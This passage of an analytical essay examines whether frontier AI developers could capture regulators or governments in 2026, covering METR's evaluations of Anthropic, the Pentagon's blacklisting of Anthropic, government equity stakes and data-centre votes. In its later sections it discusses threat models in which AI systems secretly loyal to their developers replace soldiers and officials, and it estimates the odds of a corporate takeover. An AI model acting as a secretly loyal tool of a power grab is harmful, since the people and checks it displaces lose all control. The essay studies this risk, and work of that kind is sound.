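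By then Anthropic had agreed to new terms, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six evaluators have started working inside Anthropic and that the company can't veto what they publish. It can still make them remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

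Anthropic soon used that power to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to say what kinds of evidence were missing. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

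So the public got less evidence when METR got more access. In the October review, METR saw little beyond the company's own report, but readers could see its full reasoning. In November it saw far more, but the redactions meant that readers had to take much of its judgement on trust. Anthropic's stated reason, protecting trade secrets, may well be genuine, since those secrets are valuable to its rivals. But a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason.

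*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to a grant-maker whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, notes that METR has only about 35 employees, and argues that Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time.

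The last point is the most serious, because it would apply to any evaluator, however scrupulous. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are evidence that it has not simply gone along with the company so far, but they can't show what METR would do if its conclusions threatened to delay a product worth billions of dollars. Finding a replacement everyone trusts would also be difficult. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

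An evaluator such as METR makes no binding rules, so if it were lenient it would not yet be a captured regulator. That would change if a law accepted private reports as proof of compliance. The companies that signed September's White House accord have already promised to use outside auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic's leaked bill would let anyone do this work without a licence.

### Which kinds of spread are likely in AI?

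Capture is most likely to spread between developers, provided that the rule saves all of them money. A weak national law or a narrow definition of a reportable incident would help every large American developer, whichever one had lobbied for it. The best chance of stopping this spread is for one developer to oppose the others, as United did over airline regulation. Anthropic may have a reason to do so, because strict rules would cost it less if it already follows them. But no developer has much reason to resist a rule that is cheap for both itself and its rivals.

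Capture is more likely to spread between regulators if they accept each other's approvals. OpenAI asked California to treat companies that had signed Europe's code of practice as complying with state rules. Such an arrangement spares companies duplicate paperwork, and it is harmless while the original check is strict. If that check becomes lenient, every regulator that relies on it becomes lenient too. A single private evaluator whose reports satisfied California, New York and the European Union would create the same weakness, even if no company had lobbied officials in any of the three.

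Competition for investment will probably do more than capture to spread lenient rules from one country to another. A government that wants data centres, or early access to the best models, has a reason to offer easier rules before anyone asks for them. The pressure will be strongest on countries with small markets, because a developer would lose little by leaving them. The European Union's market is big enough for most companies to accept its rules, as Google did when it signed the code. American developers' influence is unlikely to pass directly to China, because Chinese companies answer to a government that has shown it can discipline them. But the American and Chinese governments may each cite the other's leniency as a reason for their own.

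Other industries can copy AI companies' political methods as easily as AI companies copied crypto's, though the 2026 results give them little reason to. Capture could spread from AI the way it spread from railroads to trucks only if there were a lasting AI agency whose responsibilities grew. If Congress created one and later had it regulate robots or self-driving cars, the agency might protect those newer industries better than today's AI developers, just as the railroads' regulator protected trucking companies better than railroads.

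## Would the limits that held earlier firms also hold frontier AI developers?

Most of the limits that held earlier firms still apply to frontier AI developers. In 2026 the Pentagon removed one leading developer's models from its systems in about seven months, and American voters opposed data centres in nearly all local ballots on them. The main reason to expect the future to differ from the past is that AI may one day do the work of soldiers and officials. Every past seizure of power has needed their cooperation.

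### The Pentagon against Anthropic

By early 2026 the American military relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models, including in Maven, a Palantir system that sorts and analyses intelligence. Anthropic's terms prohibited using the models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion.

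Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until that Friday to accept. Amodei kept the two prohibitions. But he repeated that the military could use Claude to automate missile defence, according to Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*.

According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), officials threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work. Their other threat was to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president power over production for national defence, and use Claude without the company's consent. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, points out that the second threat contradicts the first, since it treats Claude as essential to national defence. Someone on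 the Pentagon's side told Axios that the talks were continuing only because "we need them and we need them now".

Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Hegseth chose to label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government signalled that it would cut ties with Anthropic, according to Invezz's *Anthropic to challenge Pentagon supply-chain risk designation in court* (2026). On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. It had stopped using them by early October, about a month late, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

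Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco called one of them unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered permitted (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

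On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials backed the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it.

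The American government can evidently still punish a leading AI developer. Anthropic says the Pentagon's blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But the company never accepted the Pentagon's terms, and unlike Mikhail Khodorkovsky and Jack Ma, it could turn to an independent court, where a judge blocked the widest ban.

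The case is less reassuring about whether state power protects the public, because Hegseth used that power to fight a company's restrictions on surveillance and weapons. His supporters could answer that elected leaders should decide how the military uses its tools, and that a supplier with a veto over military operations would be a danger. People who accept that answer will see democratic control of a powerful company, while others will see a government removing one of the few checks on its own use of AI.

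### Would government shares bring control or a common interest?

On 5 June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). That month Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer, a one-time 50 percent levy on AI companies, paid in shares. The shares would go into a public fund with voting rights and seats on company boards, according to a column in Daily Maverick. In July OpenAI's Sam Altman was suggesting that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their equity to a national fund, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026).

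The US government could take stakes in AI developers, as it did in 2025 when it took about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel. Votes and board seats would give officials some control over the developers, but any stake would also give the government a financial reason to go easy on them. If a safety rule cut the value of a $1 trillion company by a tenth, a government that owned 5 percent would lose $5 billion, and one that owned half would lose $50 billion. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman warns that such a fund may protect AI companies from regulation and competition, which might also explain why a developer would offer shares.

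British history has examples of both effects. Parliament used the East India Company's rescue loan to start supervising it. But after Iran nationalised the oil of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which the British government mostly owned, British intelligence helped overthrow Iran's prime minister.

The two episodes of 2026 suggest different answers. In the Pentagon dispute, the government was trying to control a firm that opposed it. Owning shares in the firms would bring the government's interests closer to theirs, especially if the companies chose the terms, as in Altman's plan.

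### Rivals and courts

Competition between developers made it much easier for the Pentagon to drop Anthropic. Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI were available to replace Claude, so Anthropic couldn't use the military's dependence on it to get its way. The same competition means that any developer that insists on safeguards can lose the contract to a rival.

Rivalry among developers therefore protects well against one of them dominating the government, but poorly against rules that suit them all. The opposing super PACs of 2026 don't change that, since both camps could accept a national law that is cheap to comply with.

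Courts can also still restrain powerful companies, but they may be too slow for AI. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A judge ruled against the company in August 2024 but declined in September 2025 to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. The case moved much faster than the campaign against Standard Oil, but ChatGPT did not exist when it began and had hundreds of millions of users by the time the judge chose a remedy. Antitrust law is also less useful against AI developers while several of them compete, because none has a monopoly to break up.

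### Data centres on the ballot

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly every one (Political Wire, "Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure", November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota (Capital B, "Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects", November 2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

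Polls also show strong support for regulating AI itself. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9 percent wanted faster development with fewer rules. Pew Research Center found that year that 58 percent of adults worried the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, compared with 21 percent who worried it would go too far.

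By Culpepper's reasoning, this attention should make AI companies weaker than most industries. But a rule about how to audit an AI model is much easier to ignore than a large data centre near people's homes. Someone who votes against a data centre because of the water it uses may have no opinion on audits. Polls have a similar weakness, because the preferences people give an interviewer may not affect how they vote. Public attention will therefore probably limit where companies build data centres before it limits the AI models they develop, and a company that loses a local vote can try another town.

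### How big are AI companies compared with governments?

The Daily Maverick column notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have a combined valuation of nearly $4 trillion, about the size of India's GDP. This comparison makes the companies look more powerful than they are, because a valuation reflects all the profits investors expect in future, while GDP measures a single year's output.

A fairer measure compares a company's yearly revenue with its home government's. For OpenAI, the table compares an annual rate from Fortune's "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating" (December 2026) with federal revenue for 2025. All the figures are rounded, and the East India Company's is Robert Clive's forecast for Bengal.

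| Company | Yearly revenue | Home government's revenue | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company, after 1765 | £3.4 million | £10 million | 34% |
| General Motors, 1955 | $12.4 billion | $65 billion | 19% |
| Alphabet, Google's parent, 2025 | $400 billion | $5.2 trillion | 8% |
| OpenAI, late 2026 | $50 billion | $5.2 trillion | 1% |

General Motors was therefore about twenty times as large as OpenAI by this measure. It also had strong political connections, and its president became defense secretary in 1953. But its size didn't protect it from regulation once the public was angry. In 1966, after the company admitted to investigating its critic Ralph Nader, Congress imposed federal safety standards on cars.

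If OpenAI's revenue tripled every year and federal revenue stayed the same, in just under three years OpenAI's revenue would equal 19 percent of federal revenue, as General Motors' did. But OpenAI's revenue barely changed in the two months to the end of November.

The stock market may give AI companies more influence than their revenue does. Zuckerman notes that seven technology companies with large investments in AI make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A president who badly damaged those companies would also damage many voters' pensions.

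### Chips, electricity and permission to build

Frontier AI developers depend heavily on other companies and on governments. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips they use, many of which Nvidia designs. A large data centre can draw hundreds of megawatts, so it needs a power supply that utilities and their regulators must often approve. It also needs land and building permits, usually from a local government. Governments can delay or refuse many of these.

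Oil companies and railroads needed permits as well, but they often owned the oil field or the track. An AI developer's main asset is a model, which is easy to copy but expensive to run for millions of customers. Developers also depend on investors, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both struggled to make a profit. Losing public contracts threatens developers less while most of their customers are private, which helps explain how Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon.

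Officials won't necessarily use this leverage. A government that wants its country to lead in AI will be reluctant to withhold chips or electricity, and a local government may want the tax revenue.

### Could AI replace the people every coup has needed?

Rulers depend on soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry out policy and enough people to keep working. When they refuse, the ruler may fall, as Jacobo Arbenz did in 1954 after Guatemala's army would not fight for him. A company that wanted to seize a government would have to win over these same groups, who have no reason to obey it.

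Forethought argues that advanced AI could remove this limit if systems loyal to one leader, or secretly loyal to their developers, replaced soldiers and officials. It also warns that a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves, giving them a large advantage in planning and developing weapons.

The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse or warn others. If a plot needs 1,000 people, each with an independent 1 percent chance of refusing or warning someone, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 percent. If machines did most of the work and the plot needed only ten people, the chance would be 0.99^10, or about 90 percent. Real plots can survive some refusals, so the actual difference is smaller, but the need for many accomplices is still a strong protection.

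80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy and educated people produce more and pay more tax. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, governments would have less reason to care what citizens wanted. This could happen without a coup or an end to elections, and it would give the companies more bargaining power, making them more likely to capture lawmaking.

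These arguments concern AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when Forethought published its report. Models have improved much since then, but armies and police forces still consist mainly of people. Forethought also includes heads of state and military officials among the most likely coup leaders. They already command armed forces, so a president might use automation to escape the law before a company could use it to overthrow one.

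### What if a government can't do without a developer?

A developer could gain power over a government without any plot if officials came to depend on its systems. The Pentagon came close to depending on Claude in this way. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that relying on one model had been a mistake (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reports that the removal of Claude ran late because so many systems contained it.

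Michael said the change had gone well and that many Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Both men had reasons to say so, since Michael was defending the policy and Palantir sells Maven to the military. But the Pentagon did replace Claude, which counts against the idea that governments are already trapped.

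There are three main replies to the fear that developers will become too powerful to control. One is that several companies make similar models, so a government can buy from more than one, as Forethought recommends. This works only while the models stay similar. 80,000 Hours warns that a company whose AI could improve itself might pull far ahead of its competitors, and a government could then switch to another supplier only by accepting a much worse system.

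Governments can also use AI to find security flaws or check what developers tell them. Their access may currently lag behind the public's. An American official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could achieve as much as four hours on government systems. Better access would help officials supervise developers, but it would also strengthen a president who wanted to escape oversight.

The last reply is that police can enter a data centre and a utility can cut off its power. A building that uses as much electricity as a small city is impossible to hide. Someone could copy a model and take it elsewhere, but running it on a large scale would require another building full of chips. Physical control is the best of the three protections because it doesn't depend on the developer's cooperation. It would be hard to use if hospitals, banks and the army all needed the same data centre, and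 useless if the people in charge of the police supported the developer.

### Is an AI developer like the East India Company?

The historian William Dalrymple presents the East India Company in *The Anarchy* (2019) as a warning about corporate power today. He accepts that no modern corporation has the company's military strength, but thinks many have tried to copy its success in making the state serve its interests. A century after it was founded, the company had only 35 permanent employees at its head office. By 1803 it had an army of nearly 200,000 men, about twice the size of Britain's.

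Parts of the comparison fit AI developers well. A small group of people could direct an enormous workforce of AI systems, and the company's lobbying, rescue loan and payments to the Treasury could all have modern equivalents.

The East India Company conquered a region where the Mughal empire was collapsing, months by sea from the government that had chartered it. The leading American AI developers have their headquarters, and much of their computing power, inside the territory of the world's strongest military. They have no soldiers, and none has a monopoly. The Company's conquest is therefore a poor model for what AI developers might do at home. It is a better model for what a foreign developer might do in a small or weak country that relied on it for public services.

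The East India Company's dependence on people also helped end its rule, when soldiers in its army rebelled in 1857. An AI company that somehow acquired an army of AI systems might never face such a rebellion.

### How far should each point move the estimate?

The table shows how each point should change an estimate drawn from the historical record. The ratings are judgements, because nobody has measured the effects. The middle column is about a single firm replacing the government of a rich democracy, and the last column is about capture of AI rules.

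| Point | Replacing a government | Capturing AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| The state can still punish developers | No change, since earlier firms faced this too | Slightly lower |
| The government takes large stakes | Little change | Moderately higher |
| Several developers compete | Slightly lower | Slightly lower, except for rules they all want |
| Courts are slow compared with AI | Little change | Slightly higher |
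| Voters dislike data centres and want regulation | Little change | Moderately lower for building permits, slightly lower for technical rules |
| Revenue is small compared with the government's | No change while it stays small | No change while it stays small |
| Developers need chips, power and permits | Slightly lower | Little change |
| AI could replace soldiers and officials | Much higher, if governments allow it | Slightly higher |
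| A government can't replace one developer's systems | Moderately higher | Moderately higher |

The row on soldiers matters far more than the others to the chance that a firm replaces a government. The corrected historical estimate of that chance was 0.44 percent per country per decade. If there is a 20 percent chance that a government will hand most of its soldiers' work to AI early in the next decade, and doing so would make a takeover by a firm twenty times as likely, the new estimate is 0.8 × 0.44 + 0.2 × 8.8, or about 2.1 percent. If the chance of automation is only 2 percent, the estimate is about 0.6 percent, slightly above the historical one.

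Both inputs are invented, and we can't get better ones from history because no army has ever replaced most of its soldiers with machines. Governments have some control over both. They decide how many soldiers to replace, and they can make a takeover less likely by buying from several developers and not letting any one person command most of the machines.
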